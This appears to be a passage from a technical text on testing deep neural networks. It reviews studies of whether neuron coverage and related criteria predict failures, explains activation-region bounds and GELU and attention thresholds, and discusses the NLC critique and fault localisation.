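Transformers are difficult to verify because their attention layers multiply calculated values together and use smooth curves. Fixing every ReLU as on or off doesn't make such a network linear, so the verifier has to bound and split the curves as well. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, compared with billions of parameters in today's large language models. They also use a substitute for one standard component to make verification easier. They classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly, and the properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. Even so, the winner left 39% of the instances unsolved.

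In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier doesn't check Sentence-BERT, only a small classifier that receives 30 numbers and has 128 hidden neurons. For each sentence, the benchmark uses a set of generated rewordings and the smallest box that contains all of their number lists. A proof covers every point in the box, but other rewordings could fall outside it. The box also contains points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may not correspond to anything a user could type.

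## Whether higher coverage goes with more failures found

Verifiers leave many properties of large networks unsettled, so testers still need a way to judge a test suite. If coverage is a good measure, suites with higher coverage should contain more failures. Researchers have checked this by building hundreds of suites, measuring each suite's coverage, counting its failures, and calculating a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. In rank correlation, which compares only the order of the suites, 1 means that a suite with more coverage always has more failures, and −1 means that it always has fewer. A value near 0 means that coverage does not help predict which of two suites has more failures.

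### The effect of suite size

Large suites activate more neurons and contain more failures than small ones, even if coverage is unrelated to failures. If a network mislabels 5% of all images, a suite of 100 images contains about 5 failures and a suite of 1,000 contains about 50. The larger suite also has higher coverage. A study that mixed the two sizes would therefore find a strong correlation between coverage and failures, but this would not help a tester choose between two suites of 1,000 images.

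Ma and colleagues' experiment with adversarial examples did not control for the size of the test suite. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) added this control for k-multisection coverage on ResNet-20, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. A set of 5,000 ordinary images covered 58.53% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

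Code coverage has the same weakness in ordinary programs. Inozemtseva and Holmes, cited by Chen and colleagues, compared test suites of equal size for Java programs and found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and the ability to find faults. So a modest correlation for neural networks would not make neuron coverage worse than the code coverage that inspired it.

### Suites with different shares of adversarial inputs

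In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the size of the suites fixed. For each network and attack method, they built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs. They chose the proportion of adversarial inputs in each suite at random and filled the rest with ordinary inputs, so some suites were almost entirely adversarial and others almost entirely ordinary. Suites of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results.

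They tested nine networks, including two that steer a car and one that recognises spoken words. The table shows how five criteria correlated with the share of adversarial inputs, using one attack per network. The attack was CW for the image classifiers, blocked-out patches for the steering networks, and small changes to the recordings for the speech network. Surprise coverage here is the likelihood-based version, in which an input is surprising if the neuron values it produces are unlikely given those produced by the training data.

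| Network | Neuron | K-multisection | Neuron boundary | Strong activation | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | −0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-100) | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
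| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | −0.26 | 0.24 | −0.34 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Dave (steering) | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Chauffeur (steering) | 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSpeech (speech) | −0.79 | −0.51 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Chen and colleagues count a correlation of 0.4 or higher as moderate. The correlation for neuron coverage did not reach that level in any of their 29 combinations of network and attack. For k-multisection coverage, it reached 0.4 in one combination and was negative in 13. Strong activation coverage, which counts neurons pushed above their training maximum, did best among the criteria based on individual neurons. Its correlation reached 0.4 in five combinations and was negative in three.

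The correlation between strong activation coverage and failures found depends heavily on the attack. On ResNet-20 it was 0.72 with FGSM images but only 0.14 with CW images. Chen and colleagues explain that CW looks for the smallest change that works, while FGSM does not. This fits earlier evidence from Ma and colleagues that neurons cross their limits because an image has changed a lot, whether or not the label is wrong. On the Dave steering network, the correlation was 0.53 for images with blocked-out patches and −0.65 for images with altered lighting. A tester who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect cannot tell which case applies.

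Surprise coverage gave the best positive results in the study, with at least a moderate correlation on five of the nine networks. It did poorly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the networks classify only 65% to 71% of ordinary images correctly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the low accuracy, because the method compares each input with training data for the label the network assigned, and that label is often wrong. On VGG-16, the adversarial images were more surprising than ordinary ones, but their scores were so close together that they fell into only a few buckets and added little coverage.

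The positive results also depend on the upper limit of the surprise scale, which the tester sets to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of traffic signs. Chen and colleagues first set it high enough to include every input. When they lowered it to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth, the correlation on LeNet-5 fell from about 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08. On ResNet-20 it fell from 0.54–0.71 to about −0.85. Adversarial inputs tend to have the highest scores, so the lower limit probably excluded many of them and left mostly adversarial suites with fewer inputs to fill the buckets. There is no established rule for choosing the limit, and a tester who has not found any failures cannot check whether a choice works.

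Sign-sign coverage, the criterion modelled on MC/DC, took too much computation for the full study. Chen and colleagues tried it on VGG-16 with CW images, using 200 suites of 1,000 images each. Suites with more adversarial images tended to cover fewer neuron pairs, with a correlation of −0.54. This result comes from one network and one attack, but it doesn't support the idea that a more demanding criterion would work better.

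### Failures among ordinary inputs

All these results use adversarial inputs as a proxy for failures. A criterion can therefore score well by reacting to traces that an attack leaves in an image, such as faint noise across the background. Most users never attack a network, and the failures they encounter come from ordinary inputs.

Chen and colleagues also built suites from ordinary inputs alone and counted wrong answers. Of 61 combinations of network and criterion, 45 showed no significant correlation between coverage and wrong answers, 13 showed a weak positive one and 3 a negative one. No correlation reached 0.4, even for surprise coverage.

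The suites were too similar for this result to be strong evidence against coverage. VGG-19 mislabels about 35% of ImageNet test images, so a random suite of 1,000 contains about 353 failures, and the number typically varies by about 15 from one suite to the next. For LeNet-5, the average is 13 and the typical variation is about 4. When the number of failures hardly changes, chance differences between suites can easily hide a real link with coverage. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to the small number of errors. A more sensitive experiment would pick suites with very high and very low coverage from the same pool of images and compare their failures.

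### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, created larger differences in coverage by changing the images themselves. They modified two gradient attacks, PGD and CW, to also reward images that produce similar values across all the neurons in a layer.

An attack that evens out the values in a layer can raise neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues rescale each layer's values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose four neurons in a layer have the values 10, 1, 1 and 0, which become 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. With a threshold of 0.2, only one neuron counts as covered. If the attack changes the original values to 5, 3, 3 and 1, they become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and three neurons count as covered.

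Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the weight of the second goal relative to fooling the network from 0 to 100,000. They applied the attacks to sets of 100 images, with every class equally represented at the start. This gave them 2,095 test suites for six classifiers and two steering networks. A failure was a wrong label or a steering angle in the wrong 2-degree interval.

Eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds give 64 results. Only 2 showed a strong positive correlation (at least 0.7) between coverage and the share of images that failed, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Another 8 had no correlation to report, possibly because every image in those suites failed.

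These totals make the relationship look more consistent than it was. The two strong positive correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same network and the same attack at neighbouring thresholds. Most of the 33 negative correlations were weak. The only strong one, −0.83, was for DenseNet121 with a threshold of 0. The original images already covered 96.46% of this network's neurons, and the second goal raised that figure by at most 0.06%, so the correlation is based on very small differences in coverage. For ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59. Higher coverage went with more failures on some networks and fewer on others.

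The second goal may also have weakened the attacks. The average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% with a weight of 0 to 35% with a weight of 100,000. At high weights, the attack mainly evens out the neurons, and changing the label counts for little. Failures could therefore become rarer as coverage rises even if higher coverage isn't the cause. A fairer control would add an unrelated goal of equal strength and check whether the attacks weaken as much. The second goal also didn't always raise coverage: on one of the steering networks, coverage fell by an average of 16% at the highest threshold.

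Harel-Canada and colleagues warn about using coverage as a target for generating tests, but they do not claim that higher coverage causes fewer failures. The trade-off matters for test generation whatever its cause. A search that puts effort into coverage has less left for finding failures. DeepXplore found 12% fewer disagreements when its coverage goal was on, which is a milder version of the same trade-off.

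Their generated images also became less realistic. One of their two measures of realism, the Fréchet Inception Distance, runs the original and changed images through a separate image classifier and compares the values they produce in one of its last layers. Higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 results on realism, and with more natural images in 1. Higher coverage also tended to make a network's answers less varied. The suites started with equal numbers of every class, but some labels come with higher coverage than others, and raising coverage pushed images towards those labels. A tester learns little about the other classes from a suite in which most wrong answers are "frog".

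According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier and smaller study by Li and colleagues (2019) used two datasets and concluded that searching for adversarial inputs may contribute more to finding errors than coverage does. The many failures found by tools that combine the two may therefore come mostly from the search. Li and colleagues also reported that adversarial inputs are spread widely over the same regions of neuron values as ordinary inputs. If so, a criterion that divides neuron values into regions and counts them can hardly distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason for their own weak results.

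### Coverage and robustness

Coverage could still be useful if the tests that raise it help build better networks. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked for a link between coverage and robustness in 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with FGSM, JSMA and CW, and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, which gave 75 more networks. The study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

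One measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an input must change before its label can change. A score of 0.05 means changes smaller than 0.05 should not change the label. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29. The only positive correlation, also weak, was between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

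This part of the study gives little guidance on choosing tests, because Dong and colleagues measured every network's coverage with the same ordinary test images. The differences in coverage therefore came from the networks. A network with many rarely active neurons has low coverage on any reasonable set of tests, and its robustness does not depend on which tests someone runs.

Their comparison of networks before and after retraining is more relevant. They measured how much coverage the adversarial images added to the test set and how much more robust the network became after retraining. The two were unrelated for every criterion except top-k neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, where a larger gain in coverage went with a smaller gain in robustness. The comparison used 42 retrained networks for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10, so it could have missed a weak link. In their 2022 replication, Yang and colleagues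 similarly found that misclassified images that raised coverage were no better for retraining than those that did not.

Dong and colleagues also measured how the criteria correlate with each other. Neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, top-k neuron coverage and surprise tended to rise and fall together. The two boundary criteria, which count neurons whose outputs go beyond the limits seen in training, correlated with each other but had no correlation or a weak negative one with the rest. A result for neuron coverage therefore cannot be assumed to hold for boundary coverage. Most of the more favourable results for neuron-based criteria in Chen and colleagues' study came from the boundary criteria.

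### Many failures with one cause

The studies so far count wrong answers, but a hundred wrong answers can have a single cause. Suppose one test suite contains 50 misread pictures of a 4, all because the network mistakes a 4 with a closed top for a 9. Another contains 10 misread digits with five different causes. The first suite has more failures, but a developer would learn more from the second about what is wrong with the network. Counting wrong answers is like counting crashes instead of bugs in ordinary software, where a tester can usually tell bugs apart by tracing them to lines of code. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to separate failures by cause, because this would take a lot of manual work.

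In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used a program to group misclassified images that resemble each other and that the network gets wrong in a similar way. They counted each group as one fault. On four datasets and five networks, they found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults in suites of ordinary images.

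They did find a positive correlation for a measure called geometric diversity, which does not involve the network under test at all. A separate image classifier, VGG-16, turns each image into a list of numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. If V is the table with one row per image, the diversity of a suite S is

G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

where det is the determinant and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. With two images and two features, this is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two rows span. Images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a diversity of 1. Images with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which are nearly alike, give 0.01. Two identical images give 0, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The number of images must also not exceed the number of features, or the determinant is always zero.

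Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that geometric diversity indicated faults far better than coverage did and took less time to compute. The comparison probably favours diversity somewhat, because their program groups failures partly by image features. A suite with varied features will therefore tend to contain more groups, regardless of how the network behaves internally. The number of "faults" also depends on how similar two images must be to share a group. Still, any alternative to random sampling should beat geometric diversity, because testers can measure diversity without running the network or having access to its neurons.

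### Language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) studied coverage in six language models, the largest a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They examined whether coverage reacts to errors and to variety, and whether it helps to generate failures.

For the first, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two versions of each with small changes to letters or words. The changes in the noisy version left the model's answer the same, as when "How" became "Htow", while those in the adversarial version made it wrong, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". They then added either the noisy set or the adversarial set to the original texts. The two sets were the same size and had similar alterations, so any difference in coverage should come from the errors.

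The noisy and adversarial texts raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In the models that work like today's chatbots, neuron boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the noisy texts and 22.1 with the adversarial ones. Over 33 combinations of model type and criterion, Ren and colleagues put the average extra coverage from errors at 0.32%. Elsewhere in the paper they give 0.28%, and the values in their table work out to about 0.23 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations, so errors do raise coverage, but by far too little for a tester to notice. This comparison is better controlled than the image experiments because the noisy texts rule out both suite size and the alterations themselves as explanations.

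The way Ren and colleagues measured coverage may have hidden some errors. They averaged each neuron's values over all the words in a text. If one misspelled word in a text of 100 words gives a neuron the value 10 and all the others give it 0, the average is 0.1. Coverage based on each neuron's highest value for any word might be more sensitive to that misspelling.

Coverage was a much better indicator of variety. Ren and colleagues compared a suite of 5,000 different texts with suites of many slightly altered copies of a few texts. A criterion passed if it ranked the varied suite first, a large suite of near-copies second and a smaller suite of near-copies third. On classification tasks, the criteria passed in 26 of 33 cases. In a similar test of class balance, a criterion had to rank a suite with two classes first, a suite with one class second and a one-class suite with half as many texts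 third. The criteria passed in 30 of 33 cases.

Ranking three suites at random would give the right order one time in six, or about 5 or 6 times out of 33. But the last two suites differ mainly in size, and adding texts rarely lowers coverage, so part of each ranking is almost automatic. The comparisons between suites of equal size are more informative. For the language model BERT, boundary coverage was 49.6% for the varied texts and 32.3% for the same number of near-copies. It was 49.6% for two classes and 42.0% for one. Coverage therefore measures something useful about a suite, and Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose which texts to pay people to label. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' work on images suggests that a tester may be able to measure variety with less computation by using the inputs alone.

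The third experiment, described earlier, compared random and guided changes to text. Random changes produced 1,589 adversarial inputs in 10,000. Guidance from neuron coverage raised this to 1,604, strong activation coverage to 1,801, neuron boundary coverage to 1,815, and all three together to 2,045. The largest gain, 4.56 percentage points, matches the figure in the paper's abstract, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of these results. The 15 extra inputs from neuron coverage could easily be due to chance, but the gains from the other criteria are probably too large for that.

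Ren and colleagues think even a weak signal can have a cumulative effect, because the search keeps texts that raise coverage and changes them again. However, their random baseline appears to have changed only the original texts, while the guided search could change a text several times. Combining three criteria gave a larger gain, but part of it could come from the search keeping more texts. Wen and colleagues' comparison avoided this problem, and looking for new neuron values still helped. Coverage can therefore help a search somewhat even when it is a poor way to rank finished suites.

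Since 2025, researchers have tried using coverage to recognise harmful prompts, such as those written to get around a chatbot's safety training. They expect these prompts to produce combinations of neuron values that normal questions rarely do. This is easier than finding unknown failures, because the developer has examples of both kinds of prompt and can adjust the method until it separates them. Given Ren and colleagues' results with noisy texts, developers could check any such detector on harmless questions with spelling mistakes. These also push many neurons past their usual limits, so a detector that has seen only well-written questions might flag them as harmful.

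## Where the comparison with program branches breaks down

Coverage depends much more on the variety in a test suite than on the errors it finds. One likely reason is that a neuron resembles a branch in how a computer evaluates it, but not in what it contributes to the task. Pei and colleagues, who started the comparison with code coverage, acknowledged that networks have no explicit branches. They argued that a neuron with a low output has little influence on later neurons, much as a statement that never runs doesn't affect the rest of a program.

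### A change of slope

A programmer writes a branch because two groups of cases need different treatment. For example, a login form may reject a five-character name but accept a six-character one. Training does not place the point where a ReLU switches between inactive and active for this kind of reason, and the neuron's output is continuous at that point.

This reverses the usual advice about where to test. Suppose a neuron should compute ReLU(17a − 2), as the middle neuron in the toy network's second layer does when b = 1, but training produces ReLU(17a − 2.1). The switch then moves from about a = 0.118 to about 0.124. The neuron's output is wrong by 0.04 at a = 0.12 and by 0.1 at a = 0.5. A misplaced ReLU switch therefore causes its largest error away from the switch, whereas an off-by-one fault in a program gives a wrong answer only at the edge, so the tester has to look there.

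Different activation patterns can also compute the same function. In the three-neuron network from earlier, the output is zero both when every neuron is off and when every neuron is on.

Pei and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that each neuron tends to respond to its own feature of the input. They compared 100 pairs of images of the same digit with 100 pairs of different digits, using a LeNet-5 classifier with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and images of different digits shared 46. Two unrelated sets of 84 neurons would share about 26, so which neurons are active depends at least partly on the digit. But more than half of the neurons that respond to one digit also respond to a different one, whereas a login check never both accepts and rejects the same name.

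Ordinary programs can have continuous branches too, such as the bank's fee rule at €100. A tester can still check both sides of that branch, because the bank has written down what the fee should be.

### How many patterns can occur

A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ conceivable activation patterns, but many of them cannot occur. Each ReLU in the first layer cuts the input space along a straight line (or, with more inputs, a flat surface). Two lines divide a plane into four regions, but three lines divide it into at most seven, not eight. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general formula, which Zaslavsky proved in 1975. With d inputs, n cuts produce at most

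C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. For 100 ReLUs and two inputs, this is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051, compared with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Each added layer can divide every existing region again, so multiplying the limits for the layers gives an upper limit for a deep network. Serra and colleagues tightened this limit by accounting for neurons that are off. If only three neurons in a layer are on, the next layer receives only three varying numbers, which limits how many new regions it can create. In their example, a network with two inputs and six ReLUs in three layers has 64 conceivable on-off patterns. Their formula gives an upper limit of 30, and 20 occur.

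The toy network also has two inputs and six ReLUs, but all its biases are zero and one neuron never switches on. Except at the origin, only four patterns occur, separated by the lines a = 2b/17, a = 8b/13 and a = b.

For networks that people use, the limits are still far too high to list every region. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. The formula limits each layer to about 2.4 million regions, and multiplying across the six layers gives a limit of about 1.8 × 10³⁸ for the network, which is far below 2³⁰⁰.

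The formula hardly helps for images, because Zaslavsky's limit equals 2ⁿ when a layer has n ReLUs and the network has at least n inputs. An MNIST classifier with 784 input pixels and a first layer of 100 ReLUs could in principle have all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns in that layer.

Serra and colleagues also counted the regions of trained networks exactly, using a solver to find every pattern that some permitted image produces. They trained ten MNIST classifiers for each way of dividing 22 ReLUs between two hidden layers. There are 2²², or about 4.2 million, conceivable patterns, but the limit depends heavily on the width of the first layer:

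| ReLUs in first and second layers | Upper limit on regions |
|---|---|
| 1 and 21 | 23 |
| 2 and 20 | 254 |
| 5 and 17 | 35,443 |
| 11 and 11 | 2,449,868 |

The actual numbers of regions in the trained networks varied similarly with the layer widths. A narrow first layer limits the number of regions because the later layers depend only on its few outputs. Counting the regions took about 450,000 times as long for networks with layers of 19 and 3 as for those with layers of 1 and 21, and all of these networks were small, with only 22 ReLUs each.

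Regions also make poor test requirements. Serra and colleagues warn that a network may have so many regions that each training image falls in its own. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 top-k patterns. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary inputs are very sparse in the finely divided spaces that coverage criteria define. Uncovered regions are therefore normal, and testers can learn little from them about what the tests have missed.

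Ordinary programs can also have too many paths to test, so testers track which branches their tests cover instead. The equivalent for a network is to track which neurons the tests cover, and the list of neurons is short enough to complete.

### A short list fills quickly

The best-known evidence that neuron coverage is too easy to achieve comes from Huang and colleagues, who reached almost 100% on ten MNIST classifiers with 25 images. But Pei and colleagues measured only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on their three MNIST classifiers with all 10,000 test images. The difference comes mainly from how the two groups measured coverage.

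Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's values to run from 0 to 1 and set a threshold of 0.75, so a neuron counted as covered only if a test put its value in the top quarter of its layer's range. Huang and colleagues do not state a threshold for their experiment, but they describe a neuron as "not activated" when its value is 0.

Their 25 images were altered digits, although later papers often call them random test inputs. They replaced each completely black pixel with a random value between 0 and 0.1 to raise coverage. They call the pixels "input neurons", which suggests that the pixels counted towards the total. If so, the result is much less surprising. Each network had 784 pixels and between 60 and 500 hidden neurons, so at least 60% of its "neurons" were pixels, and the random values switched on nearly all the black ones.

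*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) provides clearer evidence that the threshold matters. At a threshold of 0, two inputs were enough for 100% neuron coverage on LeNet-1, because most inputs activate all its neurons. Many more inputs that exposed wrong behaviour had yet to be found.

Sekhon probably gave the wrong threshold for one result in the same paper that seems to contradict this. The paper reports that ten random inputs covered an average of only 30.5% of neurons on three LeNet classifiers, also at a threshold of 0. Pei and colleagues' published results for ten random inputs at a threshold of 0.75 were 32.7%, 33.1% and 25.7%, which also average exactly 30.5%, so Sekhon probably reused them.

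Neither setting is correct, because the size of a neuron's output is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this, so the network's output stays the same. But a neuron that peaked at 0.1 now peaks at 1 and passes a threshold of 0.75.

Huang and his co-authors point out that their 25 images included no adversarial examples. This is weak evidence that neuron coverage leads testers to choose the wrong inputs. For each of the ten networks, they also drew 100,000 random inputs that differed from a chosen image by at most 0.1 per pixel, and they found adversarial examples for only one network. Twenty-five tests would rarely find failures this uncommon, however the tester chose the inputs. The real problem is that a tester who stops at full coverage can stop after 25 tests.

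A finer coverage criterion takes more tests to satisfy. Sekhon proposes a criterion based on groups of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next. Tests must produce the different on/off combinations of each pair of neurons in a group. LeNet-5 has 651,720 such groups. Across the three LeNet networks, 550 generated inputs reached 98.5% neuron coverage but only 31% coverage under the new criterion. Coverage under the new criterion was 11.6% on LeNet-1 because its neurons are nearly always on, and the tests rarely produced the other combinations.

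Some of those combinations may be impossible, and proving that one is impossible may take a solver a long time. A programmer can usually delete a line of code after finding that no input can reach it, but a tester can't delete an impossible combination of neurons. The coverage percentage alone therefore doesn't show whether low coverage comes from poor tests or from many impossible requirements.

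### Activations without a switch

Many newer networks do not use ReLUs. Language models often use GELU, a smooth activation function defined as

GELU(u) = u × Φ(u)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a random number from a standard normal distribution is below u. Large positive sums pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones become almost zero:

| Weighted sum u | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
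| −3 | 0 | −0.004 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 |

A GELU neuron affects the next layer for every sum except exactly zero, so it has no "off" state. A tester can still call it "on" when its sum is positive, but the slope is 0.5 at zero and changes gradually on both sides.

GELU also makes it more important whether a criterion uses values before or after the activation function. The sums −0.25 and −1.5 both give an output of about −0.1, so a criterion based on outputs treats them as the same. The output can never fall below about −0.17. If a neuron came close to that value on the training data, a test has little room to go below the lower limit set by that data.

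Attention layers have a similar problem. For each word, an attention layer calculates a score for every word it can draw on, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer counts as attending to one word if the cut-off is 0.5, two if it is 0.1, and all three if it is 0.05. If 1,000 words have equal weights, each weight is 0.001 and none reaches any of these cut-offs, although the layer is using all the words.

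Sekhon adds that the criteria modelled on MC/DC assume a fully connected feedforward network. These criteria do not apply directly to attention networks.

A cut-off can be useful even if it doesn't match a natural division. Age has no natural break at 40, but a survey that includes people on both sides of 40 is more varied than one that doesn't. Testers can take cut-offs from the training data, as k-multisection coverage does, and Ren and colleagues found that criteria of this kind are sensitive to variety in language models. But coverage then measures how widely the tests are spread, and the meaning of "80% covered" depends on where the tester placed the cut-offs.

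### The price of avoiding a cut-off

NLC, which measures how widely neuron values vary over a test suite, has no threshold for a tester to choose. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced NLC, argues that networks work with distributions of values, so a criterion should describe those distributions without cutting them into pieces. Its eight requirements for a good criterion include using continuous values, accounting for how neurons vary together and having no settings to tune.

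Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) reply in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC lacks properties that any coverage criterion needs. Adding a test to a suite should never lower its coverage, because the earlier tests still exercise whatever they exercised before, but adding tests can lower NLC.

They show this with a single neuron, for which NLC is the variance of its output. Two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 keeps the mean at 0 but lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, so the suite's score falls even though it has twice as many tests.

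Yuan and colleagues anticipated this and update the score only when a new test raises it. The score then depends on the order of the tests:

| Order of the four tests | Tests that count | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | +10, −10 | 100 |
| +5, −10, +10, −5 | +5, −10, +10 | 72.2 |
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | all four | 62.5 |

To see how much this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues calculated NLC for the same test images in 20 random orders. The table shows how far the lowest score was below the highest.

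| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

These are the largest differences among 20 runs, and typical ones are smaller. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was only about 1% of the average score. A tester can get the same score every time by keeping the images in the same order, but a difference of a few percent between two suites may then come from the arbitrary order in which the images were stored.

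NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues answer that coverage for networks is not directly comparable to coverage for programs and that developers should aim for high values. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can still guide a tool that generates tests, because the tool needs only a score that it can try to increase. Two of these critics, Kim and Yoo, helped invent a rival criterion, surprise coverage, but anyone can check the arithmetic in their example.

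A measure without a threshold still depends on scale. Multiplying one neuron's outputs by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's behavior unchanged but increases that neuron's variance a hundredfold. Kim and colleagues found a related problem between layers. In every network they tested, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total score. They recommend reporting each layer separately, much as code coverage tools report each file.

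They also suggest replacing the sum of the covariance matrix's entries with its determinant, which better reflects the shape of the distribution. They give two matrices for three neurons whose entries both add up to 16, although different neurons vary together in each. The determinants, 56 and 48, distinguish the two cases. However, a neuron that never switches on has zero variance, which makes the determinant zero however good the tests are. The toy network already has such a neuron. Kim and colleagues say that the determinant would not solve NLC's more basic problems.

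### Finding the fault behind a failure

Pei and colleagues illustrate the value of code coverage with a program that, like program h, misbehaves for only one exact number. A coverage report shows that one part of the code never ran, and a programmer who reads that part can see the fault without finding the input that triggers it.

If a report shows that a neuron never switched on, the tester can inspect the neuron's weights but can't tell from them whether any answer would be wrong, or which one. Switching the neuron on may not help either, because a failure usually depends on many neurons together. If a classifier reads a 4 with a closed top as a 9, normally no single weight causes only that mistake. Developers usually respond by retraining, which can change every weight in the network.

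Huang and his co-authors found that most of the adversarial examples came from the middle layers' neuron pairs. This shows which layers were productive targets for the solver, but the cause of the mistakes could still lie elsewhere.

The fault that a developer can fix is often in the training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on the normal MNIST images and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the first network labelled 9 and the second labelled 1, then searched the training data for the images most similar to these. The search identified 95.6% of the mislabelled 9s. This localises the fault usefully, because a developer can correct the labels and retrain. But the method required a second network trained on clean data, which a developer with polluted data would not normally have.

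Other faults are in the training code or its settings. Kim and colleagues used the tool DeepCrime to create 101 versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier with faults that imitate common developer mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of these faulty versions, and images with small adversarial changes that did not alter the original network's answers exposed 46. The difference is too small to favour either set, but the method is promising because the experimenter knows what each fault is. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage criteria by how well they find such faults, since most studies have used only adversarial examples.

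### Tasks without a written specification

When tests leave code in an aircraft system uncovered, engineers check that code against the requirements. They may find that the tests missed a requirement, that nobody wrote the requirement down, or that the code serves no purpose and should be removed. They can't check an uncovered neuron this way because nobody assigned it a requirement.

A task such as summarising a report has no complete list of requirements to check the output against. Two very different summaries can both be good, and a fluent one can leave out the most important point. After a tester finds an input that activates a new neuron, someone still has to judge the resulting summary, which is harder.

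DeepXplore needs no specification because it compares several networks, and it can label new images by majority vote. This approach misses mistakes that the networks share, which are especially likely when the same experts built the networks with the same methods. When Sekhon tried it, it also flagged some correct answers as wrong.

Testers can write partial rules even for open-ended tasks. For example, a program can check that every number in a summary also appears in the report it summarizes. Each rule lets testers run solver-guided or random tests for one kind of error, but a summary can follow all the rules and still be misleading.

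### Where the comparison holds

Small ReLU networks with written properties most resemble ordinary programs. For ACAS Xu, engineers can state which advice is unacceptable in a given encounter, and a solver can search an activation pattern for a violation as it would a program path.

The comparison also works for the numerical code that runs a network. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score, and a standard 32-bit format can store numbers only up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. e⁸⁸ fits, but e⁸⁹ is too large, so the computer stores it as infinity. Softmax then divides infinity by infinity, which gives "not a number". Programmers prevent this by first subtracting the largest score from every score, which leaves softmax's output unchanged. If someone forgets this step, random scores between −10 and 10 will never reveal the mistake, but tests at 88 and 89 will. The number format sets this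 boundary, so a tester can find it without knowing the network's weights.

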